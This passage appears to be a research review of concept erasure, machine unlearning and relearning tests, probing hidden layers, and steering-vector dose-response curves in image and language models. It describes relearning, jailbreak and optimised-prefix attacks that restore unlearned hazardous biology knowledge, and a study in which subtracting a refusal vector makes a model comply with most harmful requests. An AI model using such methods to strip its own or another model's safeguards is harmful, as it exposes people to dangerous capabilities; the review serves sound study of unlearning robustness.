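The researchers conclude that both methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. DreamBooth is weak evidence for this because it is designed to teach a model subjects it doesn't know. The style results suggest that it taught the model something here. The score for Caravaggio's style was 0.226 in the original model and 0.099 after ESD, and DreamBooth raised it to 0.971. Restoring what the edit had hidden should bring the score back to about 0.226, so the rest of the increase probably came from the training pictures. DreamBooth could also lower accuracy. For golf balls, accuracy was 68.5% after UCE and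 fell to 15.0% after training on pictures of golf balls.

The reversed ESD training uses no pictures, so it looks like the fairer test. Its target includes a positive multiple of the shift the prompt causes in a model's noise prediction, so the interpretation depends on which model supplies that shift. The paper describes the signal as internal to the erased model, but its formula uses θ rather than θ′, the symbol for the erased model. If ESD had fully reached its own target, the prompt would shift the erased model's prediction away from the concept, and strengthening that shift should make the concept rarer. The recovery to within two points of the original model's accuracy would make more sense if the original model had supplied the shift. In that case, the edited model was trained to match a model that could still generate the concept.

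### Did the model keep the concept, or did the probe supply it?

Shi and colleagues note that the edited model may be building the concept from information in the push, though they leave other explanations open as well.

The researchers' push contains information about the erased concept. When they applied a pilot version of the cat push for ESD-x to 40 prompts for dogs, a detector found cats in 29 of the images, compared with 3 after a random push, so the push can evidently substitute for the word "cat". In the UCE model, altering the selected features without adding the original model's values brought back no cats. The autoencoders may also carry some of the concept. When the researchers passed the UCE model's activations through autoencoders and back with no push added, cats returned in 16% to 34% of images. These autoencoders had learned from the original model's activations, including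 those for cats. The main audit avoids this effect by leaving unchanged whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Three people judged a sample of the UCE images, and a majority recognised a cat in 12 of 20 after the push, against 2 of 20 after a random push. The push was identical at every position, so it couldn't specify where the ears go, and the layout of those cats must have come from the edited model. The timing results also support this, because the effect mostly survived when the model completed the second half of generation without the push. This doesn't show that the model had kept the concept of a cat, because it could also draw dogs, and a dog's layout with some cat-like features added might well pass for a cat.

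Zhu's corrections can carry far more information. At each of 20 steps, the optimiser sets 16,384 numbers using feedback from a church detector. With that much freedom, it could probably produce a church from a model that had never seen one. Zhu's scale includes the original model, at about zero nats, but has no measurement for a model that had never seen churches. If such a model needed about 260 nats, ESD's 257.6 would be good evidence of removal. If it needed 2,000, ESD would have left a great deal in place.

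Probes that supply little or nothing of the concept give better evidence. Ordinary sampling supplies only the concept's name, so the UCE model that drew churches in 85.9% of images clearly still had them. Shi and colleagues also ran the noise probe, keeping the best of 24 images for each test case. Cats came back in every case under ESD-x and in 8% of cases under UCE. Random noise contains no cats, and the low rate for UCE suggests that chance detections were rare. At least in that ESD-x model, the edit had suppressed cats rather than removed them. Unrelated fine-tuning is also informative because it doesn't supply the concept. *Erased or Dormant?* trained directly on the erased concepts, but *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) cites studies in which erased concepts resurfaced after benign fine-tuning.

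The two audits and *Erased or Dormant?* all lacked a control model that had never learned the concept. Jang and colleagues reasonably regard retraining from scratch for every erasure as impractical at scale, but retraining for a single test concept would be enough to calibrate a probe. It would be the wrong control for the feature audit, though, because separately trained networks arrange their features differently. A cat direction from one network would probably not represent cats in the other, so the push would fail whether or not it had supplied the cat in the edited model.

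Comparing an erased model with the original it was fine-tuned from would avoid that problem. Researchers could invent a creature that appears in no training data, fine-tune a copy of Stable Diffusion to draw it, and then erase it from that copy. They would then apply the same push, at the same range of strengths, to the erased copy and to the original model, which never learned the creature. If the creature appeared equally often in both, the push was supplying it. If it appeared only in the erased copy, or at a much lower strength there, the difference would measure what the erasure had left behind.

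## Language-model unlearning tested by relearning

Brief fine-tuning restored erased concepts in image models, but it was hard to tell how much of the recovery came from the training itself. Researchers have run similar relearning tests on language models, sometimes at several edit strengths and sometimes with a model that never had the knowledge for comparison. If an edit only hides knowledge, a little further training should restore it much faster than a new model could learn it.

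Xu and colleagues ran the broadest of these sweeps. They varied the learning rate and the number of unlearning requests, which together make up the unlearning dose, and then retrained the edited models. In one experiment they also varied the amount of retraining, a second dose.

### Reversible or not, catastrophic or not

Most of the experiments used two open models. Yi-6B had to unlearn arXiv abstracts and GitHub code, and Qwen2.5-7B had to unlearn maths problems from a collection called NuminaMath. The six main methods came from three families:

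- Gradient ascent, either alone or with a term that protects other abilities. That term is ordinary training on the data to keep, or a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which penalises the model for agreeing with the unwanted text, with or without the drift penalty.
- Random labelling, which trains the model on random answers in place of the true ones.

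Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether it is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. It is reversible if relearning brings accuracy on the forget set (the data to be forgotten) nearly back to its original level. It is catastrophic if unlearning also greatly reduces accuracy on the retained data. The ideal is irreversible and non-catastrophic forgetting, which permanently removes the target knowledge and preserves the model's other abilities.

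Neither axis has a numerical cut-off. The researchers classify the effect of a single unlearning request as non-catastrophic, even in the gradient-ascent runs described earlier, which lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on retained data by at least 11.5 points.

They also measured changes inside the model. For each layer they found the direction along which activations vary most, and checked whether it had turned and how far the average activation had moved. Centred kernel alignment compares the pattern of similarities between inputs before and after the edit, with 1 meaning no change. Fisher information estimates how sensitive the predictions are to each weight. Their summary number is the mean PCA distance:

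distance = (1/L) · Σ ‖ p_i(edited) − p_i(original) ‖

Here L is the number of layers, and p_i is the position of layer i's average activation in the plane of the original model's two main directions.

### Raising the unlearning dose

The table shows how gradient ascent affected Yi-6B. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on retained data. The relearning runs used the forget set. Learning rates are in millionths.

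| Learning rate | Requests | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after relearning | Retained data after unlearning | Retained data after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 5 | 100 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 6 | 100 | 0.0% | 79.2% | – | – |
| 30 | 100 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 6 | 36.3% | 70.5% | 36.1% | 58.7% |

With 100 requests, accuracy on the forget set was 0.0% at learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, so an ordinary dose-response curve would be flat between them. But relearning completely restored the model trained at the lower rate and hardly restored the one trained at the higher rate.

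Qwen2.5-7B originally solved 80.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a separate test of school maths. After gradient ascent it solved none at any of the four settings tested. Where gradient ascent had used six requests, relearning raised the score to 83.2% for a learning rate of 3 millionths, 77.8% for 5 millionths and 1.1% for 30 millionths. After 100 requests at 5 millionths, relearning left the score at zero. Yi-6B had recovered fully from that same combination, so the dose at which forgetting becomes irreversible depends on the model and the material.

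The results at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ are harder to interpret because relearning sometimes made the model worse. After six requests with the version of gradient ascent that also trains on retained data, Yi-6B still scored 77.0% on the forget set. Relearning on that set lowered the score to 61.6%, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 37.8% to 7.3%, probably because relearning used the same high learning rate as unlearning. Some of the "irreversible" forgetting may therefore be damage from the relearning test. Relearning the original model at the same settings would show how much damage the test causes.

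For gradient ascent on Yi-6B, the mean PCA distance did distinguish the doses before any relearning, measuring 11.5 at 5 millionths, 31.7 at 6 and 133.2 at 30. Xu and colleagues suggest using this distance to predict whether a model will recover, but it is less reliable for comparing methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the distance was 2.56 after gradient ascent and the model recovered to 77.2%, while after NPO the distance was only 1.26 and the model recovered to 43.6%. A small shift in a layer's average activation can evidently accompany a large loss, so the distance needs calibrating for each method as well as each model.

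### Varying the amount of retraining

Xu and colleagues varied the amount and source of the retraining data for the model at 6 millionths and 100 requests. The table shows accuracy on the forget set, and the amount of retraining data as a percentage of that set's size.

| Amount of data | From the forget set | From retained data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
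| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

If half recovery means reaching half of the original accuracy, the EC50 is below 10% for data from the forget set. It is about 55% for retained data and 61% for unrelated data, both estimated by interpolation.

Recovery from unrelated data doesn't necessarily show suppression here, because this model had also lost the ability to predict ordinary text. Training on text that didn't contain the forgotten abstracts could have restored general fluency without bringing back anything specific to the forget set. Accuracy on abstracts and code presumably means the share of next words or symbols that the model predicts correctly, and fluency is enough to predict many of those. There is no comparison with the score of a model that never saw these abstracts and programs.

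Attempts to elicit the knowledge without retraining failed almost completely. Accuracy stayed at 0.03% or lower with paraphrased inputs, a jailbreak prompt, five examples from the forget set, or weights compressed to four bits each. Someone who had tried only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### Does lasting loss require general damage?

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues never saw irreversible forgetting without general damage. They found a case they call "seemingly" irreversible and non-catastrophic only with gentler relearning and a different unlearning method, WAGLE, which restricts updates to the most influential weights. After 50 unlearning requests at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, Yi-6B's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 55.9% on retained data. Retraining on half as much data, taken from the retained set, raised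 forget-set accuracy only to 46.9%.

That test is weak because even the gradient-ascent model, which recovers fully with enough retraining, would have looked irreversible at that dose. Its accuracy was still only 45.2% after retraining on 60% of the retained data.

A second run used the full amount of unrelated data, after unlearning at 40 millionths. Accuracy rose from 27.8% to 31.5%, while the same relative amount had raised the gradient-ascent model's accuracy from zero to 65.7%. This comparison favours WAGLE, but unrelated text also has less to repair in a model whose general fluency is mostly intact. Neither run retrained on any part of the forget set, although a tenth of it had been enough to restore most of the gradient-ascent model's accuracy. Retained accuracy was also down by 14 points in the second run, so the damage wasn't negligible.

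Results for four further methods complicate the claim that irreversibility comes "only with general damage". One of them, RMU, pushes the model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. At 30 millionths it caused catastrophic damage, reducing accuracy to 2.3% on the forget set and 5.1% on retained data. Relearning then brought retained accuracy back to 56.8%, but forget-set accuracy only to 45.5%. This left the model 9 points below the original Yi-6B on retained data and 33 points below it on the forget set. The lasting loss was therefore fairly selective, even though the initial damage was general. Whether the claim holds depends partly on whether one measures the damage before or after relearning.

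In two other sweeps of unlearning strength, recovery weakened at higher doses. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) raised the share of knowledge to be forgotten from 10% to 50%. Relearning helped at every level, but the remaining gap to the original model widened once the share reached 30%. Here a higher dose means more material to relearn, so the wider gap doesn't imply that the edit removed each fact more thoroughly.

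*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) used the learning rate as the dose and asked models to correct their own answers. Stronger unlearning led to less recovery. But under two of the prompting schemes, the models also almost stopped changing their answers, and the researchers attributed the lower recovery to rigidity rather than deeper removal. A model that doesn't respond to a prompt will fail a prompt-based test even if the knowledge remains in the model.

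### Recovery or new teaching?

Relearning on the forget set trains a model on the material it is then tested on, so some of the improvement may be new learning. In one of Xu and colleagues' runs, NPO with the drift penalty finished at 83.8%, almost five points above the original model. They suggest that unlearning acted as a kind of regularisation that strengthened useful features, but extra training on the forget set seems a simpler explanation.

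In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found the same thing when they trained unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of a set of news articles. The original model scored 56.3 for reproducing the articles word for word. After the training, one unlearned model's score rose from 13.9 to 78.9, and another's from 22.5 to 73.2. Both ended above the original model, so uncovering hidden text can't explain the whole increase.

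Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from a version of TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors that was created after the model's release. The model's accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 had no knowledge of TOFU to recover, so the training must have taught it something new, such as regularities in how the questions were written, and would help an unlearned model in the same way.

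Prompts can carry information too. Feng and colleagues considered an attack that searches for a 100-token prefix to restore hazardous biology knowledge. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a prefix can encode about 100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits, and specifying the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430. They then optimised a prefix on a model that had overfitted to the test. This prefix raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, with no unlearning involved.

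After relearning, NPO models regained their accuracy when the researchers scored the letter of the answer, but not when they scored its text.

#### A model that never had the knowledge

Lee, Foote and colleagues' English-only "oracle" gives a baseline for how much a model learns from the relearning itself. They trained each model on Korean for up to 500 steps at ten learning rates, and kept the best score at each step across those rates. This also guards against results distorted by an unsuitable learning rate that damages the model during the test, as may have happened in Xu and colleagues' work.

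*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies the same idea to knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as relations between lists of numbers. Researchers gave the unlearned model and a retrained one the same update, which contained retained and new facts but no forgotten ones. They then compared what share of its own deficit each model recovered.

#### Held-out facts

An easier control is to retrain on some of the forgotten facts and test the others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a protocol that Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed in 2024. The edit targets the whole forget set, the retraining uses 80% of it, and the test covers the remaining 20%. If the facts are independent, retraining on the 80% can't teach the model the other 20%, so better performance on the held-out facts means the model had kept them.

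In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. They conclude that relearning recovers little beyond what the retraining data supplies. This is better evidence of removal than a low score before relearning, but the researchers did not try to preserve the model's other abilities during relearning, which could also have kept the score down.

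Testing on held-out facts doesn't fully answer Feng and colleagues' objection, because the held-out questions may share a style or a pattern of answers with the retraining questions. Combining this test with a control model that never knew the facts would answer it. Suppose retraining raises an unlearned model's accuracy on held-out questions from 30% to 60%, and the control model's from 25% to 35%. The control model's 10-point gain is the effect of teaching, so about 20 points of the unlearned model's gain are a sign of surviving knowledge.

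#### Training data without the answers

Some relearning results are convincing without either control because the training data is so small. Feng and colleagues cite a model whose accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Training on five examples of retained data raised it to 62.4%, and five examples can hardly teach the answers to hundreds of questions.

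Larger amounts of target data also restore accuracy quickly, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 38.9% on the same subject after gradient ascent. Training on 100 examples from that subject raised its score to 61.0% within 25 steps and 64.5% after 100, almost matching the original 64.8%. With another method in the comparison, accuracy reached only 58.4% after 100 steps.

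Relearning data that omits the answers varies in how much it helps recovery. In the benchmark *BLUR* (2025), recovery is greater when such data overlaps more with the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes much of this effect to similar sentence structure rather than similar topics.

A toy experiment in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism. Researchers erased a logical clause from a small network, and the clause came back after they trained the network on unrelated clauses. In every scenario, the fraction of the new weight change that lay along the direction of the erasure was close to 1, which means the unrelated training had mostly undone the edit.

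### What the outputs can't reveal

Reisizadeh and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model's outputs are a poor guide to what it has kept. They divide a language model into a backbone and a decoder. The decoder is the last linear layer, which turns activations into a score for each possible next token, and the backbone is everything before it. In their notation, the backbone turns the context C into a hidden state R, the decoder computes the scores WR + b, and the model samples its next token Z from those scores. S is the sensitive content, such as the answer to a question.

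They pick one direction v in the hidden state and write

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

The average hidden state is r₀. The term μ_S is the part along v that depends on the sensitive content, ζ is noise along v, and ξ is everything at right angles to v.

The decoder is insensitive to v if moving along v changes every token's score by nearly the same amount. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the deviation from equal change matters. Its largest value is ε. The theorem gives two bounds on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

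information about S in the hidden state ≥ ½ · log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

information about S in the output, given the context ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution, and τ² is the variance of the noise. The lower bound holds because noise can blur the signal along v but not erase it. For the upper bound, if the signals of two pieces of content differ by d, their scores differ by at most εd once the common shift is removed. The resulting probabilities diverge by at most ε²d²/2, and averaging this bound over all pairs gives ε² · Var(μ_S).

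If μ_S is normally distributed with variance 9 and the noise has variance 1, the hidden state contains at least ½ · log(10) ≈ 1.15 nats of information about S. The output contains at most 0.09 nats when ε = 0.1 and none when ε = 0. An edit that gradually lowered ε to 0 would therefore bring the output curve to zero, while the lower bound for the hidden state stayed at 1.15 nats.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. The noise must be normally distributed along v, and both ζ and ξ must be independent of the context and the content. In an ordinary language model, the context fully determines the hidden state, so the hidden state can't contain noise that is independent of the context. If μ_S can take only a few values, such as one for each of four answers, its entropy power is zero and the lower bound guarantees nothing. The theorem is more useful as an idealised account of how outputs and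 hidden states can diverge than as a measurement of any real model. Many unlearning methods also change the backbone, which could lower both quantities.

#### Reading answers from earlier layers

To test whether the information survives, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new decoder on each layer of several unlearned models, using 80% of the forgotten questions, and tested it on the other 20%. The models had unlearned news articles, hazardous biology or invented authors. On all three benchmarks, the new decoders recovered more information from some of the earlier layers than appeared in the models' outputs. For example, when asked for the year of a particular party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while a decoder on layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005.

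The decoders were tested on held-out questions, so they probably did not just memorise the answers. But the TOFU forget set has 400 questions about only 20 authors, so unless the researchers split it by author, a decoder could have learned about a person from one question and used that to answer another. Running the same decoders on a model that never saw the material would show how much of the recovered information comes from the decoders themselves.

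The researchers also built a method, PARS, that trains the model to defeat such decoders. On the news articles, relearning raised the word-for-word score from 0.9 to 26.8 with PARS and from 0.3 to 41.5 with plain NPO. On TOFU, both methods scored 20.4 after relearning. Making information harder to decode therefore slows relearning only sometimes.

### Restoring features in an image classifier

Jang and colleagues also looked for surviving knowledge in the intermediate layers of an image classifier, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used the test described earlier that pushes features past their original values.

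The most informative result comes from their retrained baseline, which they made by training a general pretrained model on nine of the ten classes, leaving out birds. It labelled 0% of birds correctly before restoration, and 95.7%, 99.6% and 99.4% after restoration at layers 8, 9 and 10 respectively.

Jang and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that features from pretraining had survived, since the pretraining images could well have included birds. But retraining never taught this model to label any picture "bird". Perhaps the push moved the activations so far from the other nine classes that "bird" became the highest-scoring label. Either way, the test gives a positive result for a model that never learned the classification it supposedly retained. High restoration after an unlearning method is therefore weak evidence that the method left the class intact, unless restoration is clearly higher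 than in the retrained baseline.

### Corrupting the weights before distillation

Most sweeps start with an edit whose effect on the stored knowledge is unknown. Lee, Foote and colleagues came close to controlling that effect directly, by destroying a chosen amount of the unlearned model's weights. Their method, UNDO, has three steps. They suppress the unwanted ability by ordinary unlearning, corrupt the weights, and then train the damaged model to copy the suppressed model's outputs, which is called distillation. The corrupted weights are

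(1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · random noise

In the main sweep, β was 0.1. Distillation continued until the model had either regained at least 95% of the suppressed model's performance on retained tasks or gone through the pretraining data once.

They measured resistance to relearning on a scale with two fixed points:

resistance = (UNDO − unlearned only) / (never learned − unlearned only)

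Each term is the model's performance after relearning. A value of 0 means the ability comes back as easily as after ordinary unlearning, and 1 means the model behaves like one that never had it.

Resistance to relearning rose with α for both abilities tested, Korean text and arithmetic (multiplication and division). An α of 0.2 made a noticeable difference for Korean, but arithmetic needed about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the never-learned model while using 60% to 80% of the compute of full retraining.

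This is the clearest case of a dose that changes what a model has kept while its ordinary behaviour stays roughly the same. Every version learned to copy the same suppressed model, so Korean or multiplication performance before relearning should be nearly flat when plotted against α. The rise appears only after relearning. It can't be attributed to corruption alone, because more heavily damaged models also needed longer distillation, which could have overwritten some of the remaining knowledge.

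The study also includes an ordinary dose-response curve with a sharp step. Before the distillation experiments, the researchers combined gradient ascent on multiplication and division with normal training on addition and subtraction. Accuracy on multiplication and division was 83.3% at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.5% at 8 × 10⁻⁶. Models unlearned this way quickly regained the ability under relearning, so in this case the sharp drop in accuracy accompanied suppression.

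The controlled experiments used models of 100 and 300 million parameters. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger pretrained model, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered a general knowledge score by an average of 4.88 points. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off on that model. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect they distilled too briefly, using only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining corpus.

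## The shape of the response to a steering vector

Most of the edits described so far changed a model's weights, and it was unclear how much knowledge survived. A steering vector doesn't change the weights, so any curve it produces can arise without knowledge being removed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show mathematically that S-shaped rises, peaks and falls to zero all follow from the way a language model turns scores into probabilities.

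### Steering a simplified language model

A language model's decoder gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a model that consists of little more than a decoder and a softmax. Each context has its own list of numbers h, which training can set freely, and a matrix W turns h into logits.

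They also simplify language by dividing the vocabulary into separate concepts, such as lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters, and assuming that each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token z follows each context of its own concept with probability a_z, and every other context with a smaller probability b_z. They assume that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts, and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words.

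The steering vector is the average h for contexts that express the target concept, minus the average for contexts that don't. Under these assumptions, adding α times this vector changes the probability of a token z from p(z) to

p_α(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · e^(αM(z′))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after the first group of contexts minus its average after the second. It is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

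A token's probability rises with α only while its M is above the average M of the model's current outputs. Stronger steering raises that average by favouring tokens with a high M, so most tokens become more likely until the average exceeds their M, and then less likely. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it. The tokens with the highest M never decline, and those with the lowest M decline throughout.

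In this made-up example, the model has three possible next words and the vector steers towards joy. M is 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy" and 0 for "fine".

| Strength α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "fine" | Either joyful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 94.9% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 26.9% | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 44.8% | 41.0% | 14.2% | 85.8% |
| 6 | 88.5% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

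The probability of "happy" peaks at about 45%, near α = 3.4. A plot of "happy" alone would show an inverted U, while a plot of both joyful words together would show an S-shaped curve. The weights are the same in every row, but the probability of "fine" still falls to zero, as if the word had been removed from the model.

The S-shape holds generally for the target concept. If all of its tokens share one value of M and all other tokens share another, its total probability P follows an exact logistic curve:

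log[P/(1 − P)] at strength α = log[P/(1 − P)] at strength 0 + α · (difference in M)

The prompt determines the starting value of P, which sets the position of the curve. If the two groups differ in M by 1, a concept that starts at 1% reaches 50% at α = 4.6, and one that starts at 20% reaches 50% at α = 1.4. If M varies within the groups, the curve is no longer exactly logistic, but P still rises as α increases.

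A concept's probability can also go to zero when nobody is steering away from it. This happens as α becomes very large in either direction, if none of the concept's tokens has the highest or the lowest M. The paper's text describes this limit as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives zero.

#### Damage to the rest of the model

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text. For small strengths, steering increases it by about

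½ · α² · (average variance of M)

For each context, the variance is taken over the model's next-token probabilities. Doubling a small steering strength α roughly quadruples the damage. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, where the curve is flat. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance, but this depends on the assumption of perfect training. A small amount of steering could in principle improve a model that fits its data imperfectly.

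At very large strengths, normalisation takes over. Real transformers, the usual kind of language model, rescale their activations to a standard size before computing the logits. When αv is far larger than everything else in the activations, almost nothing else survives the rescaling. The logits approach

normalised(±v) · Wᵀ

with a plus sign for positive α and a minus sign for negative α. No part of this expression depends on the prompt, so the model makes the same prediction whatever the user wrote, and its cross-entropy levels off. The simplified model has no normalisation, which is why its probabilities instead pile up on the tokens with the highest M.

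### Checks on eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. In the main experiments, they built each vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that the model wrote from an empty prompt, then added it at a middle layer.

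The predictions for single tokens and for cross-entropy held up well. Of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200, most peaked in probability and then declined, and a few kept rising. Many of these tokens were plainly related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large strengths.

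The S-shaped curve for whole concepts was less reliable. At each steering strength, the model completed 12 prompts 32 times each, and a second language model judged whether the concept was present. The prediction was right more often than wrong. Curves were messier for lying than for joy, and the predictions were less accurate when the researchers steered early layers.

In one of the failures, the curve for evil in Gemma 3 1B rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. When the researchers gave the judge examples of what not to count, most of the early rise disappeared. A reader could easily mistake an early rise like this for a second mechanism inside the model.

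### Collapse at high strength

The standard judge in those experiments accepted any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. This matters at high strengths, where steered models stop writing coherently. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, steered two chat models towards 100 concepts. Their judge classified each output as a normal answer, an expression of the concept, or corrupted text. As strength increased, the share expressing the concept generally rose to a peak and then fell, while the corrupted share rose and then levelled off.

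The first judge would probably score the output "joy joy joy" as a success, and the second would probably score it as corrupted. The same behaviour could therefore give an S-shaped curve in one study and an inverted U in the other.

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) recorded the two kinds of outcome separately. They computed a vector from the difference between a model's activations on requests it should refuse and on requests it should answer. Subtracting this vector makes the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The table compares this vector with a random one of the same length, using 100 harmful requests to Tülu-3-8B, an open model. A response is degenerate if it repeats itself or ends in a loop.

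| Dose | Complies, refusal vector | Degenerate, refusal vector | Complies, random vector | Degenerate, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 38% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| 6 | 79% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 8 | 91% | 27% | 4% | 0% |
| 10 | 62% | 78% | 5% | 0% |
| 12 | 26% | 100% | 5% | 34% |

Without steering, the model complied with 3% of the requests. Compliance peaked at a dose of 8, but more than a quarter of the responses were already degenerate. The later fall in compliance accompanied a rise in degenerate responses and doesn't mean that the model started refusing again. At a dose of 10, the refusal vector made 78% of responses degenerate, while the random vector made none degenerate, so degeneration depends on the steering vector's direction as well as its size.

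Coherence is also hard to score automatically. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. A tenfold increase in steering strength multiplied the perplexity of text from the base version of Llama-3.2 3B by 125, and the text became incoherent. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B, perplexity fell to about a third of its earlier value because the output had become repetitive (for example, "contentment contentment"), and repetition is easy to predict. One would also expect repeated emotion words near the limit at which the vector alone determines the next token.

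Low perplexity isn't a reliable sign of repetition either. Perplexity fell even further, to about a fifth, in the base version of Gemma-2 2B, but Jeong classes that model's steered output as coherent.

### Three patterns in a 35-billion-parameter model

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, classified steering vectors by the shapes of their dose-response curves. Yap trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Yap then trained linear probes on the autoencoder features to predict whether a prompt called for more or less of a trait, and passed each probe's weights through the autoencoder's decoder to get a steering vector.

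There were five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. Yap ran the model as an agent in 50 scenarios, with tools for searching the web, running code, handling files and asking the user a question. One unsteered condition and 35 steered ones gave 1,800 runs. Yap describes three patterns:

- An inverted U, for autonomy and deference. The model took more actions of its own as the strength rose, until it abruptly stopped making tool calls.
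- A "phase transition", for tool use. Moderate strengths made more runs fail to use any tool, and then a higher strength produced a burst of web searches.
- "Pure suppression", for persistence and risk calibration. The model asked the user fewer questions but did nothing else instead.

The table gives the results for two of the vectors. "Actions" is the average number of tool calls over the 50 runs, not counting questions to the user.

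| Strength | Autonomy: actions | Autonomy: runs with no tool call | Tool use: actions | Tool use: runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 100% | – | – |

Almost all of the fall in the autonomy curve occurs between strengths of 3 and 5, with no measurement in between, although Yap calls the curve smooth. At 5, no run contained a tool call. The right-hand side of this inverted U is therefore a collapse, like the one in the refusal experiment.

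For tool use, the average number of actions increased with each step in steering strength. Only the share of runs with no tool call went up and then down, so whether there is a phase transition depends on which response one plots. Three strengths are also too few to locate a transition.

The average of 4 actions is probably misleading as well. Yap reports the increase over the unsteered model as 0.39 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 13 actions at that strength. The model must have made a very large number of searches in a few runs. But it also used at least one tool in 74% of runs, up from 62% without steering, so the change wasn't limited to those few.

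#### What "pure suppression" means here

Yap defines pure suppression as the agent asking less without acting more. This describes the model's output, and doesn't establish that the model still intended to act but was blocked.

With the risk-calibration vector, the model made no tool call in 70% of runs. Yap uses this share as a rough measure of incoherence, but the unsteered model also made no call in 38% of runs. In a run with no call, the model may have answered from memory, failed to format a call correctly, or written nonsense. Each would need a different explanation, but all three are recorded as zero calls. Reading the transcripts would distinguish them. Another test would be to explicitly tell the steered model to make a particular call and see whether it still can.

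A random vector of the same length would be a useful control too, as it was for Bodin and colleagues, but Yap doesn't report one. If random vectors also stopped the model from using tools, the pattern would be a sign of general damage and have little to do with risk.

The numbers don't fully support the word "pure" either. Yap gives the risk-calibration vector's best effect on actions as 0.00 standard deviations, but a comparison across traits in the same paper gives +0.26 for that vector at a strength of 2. Both figures appear to use the same count, though the increase was not statistically significant.

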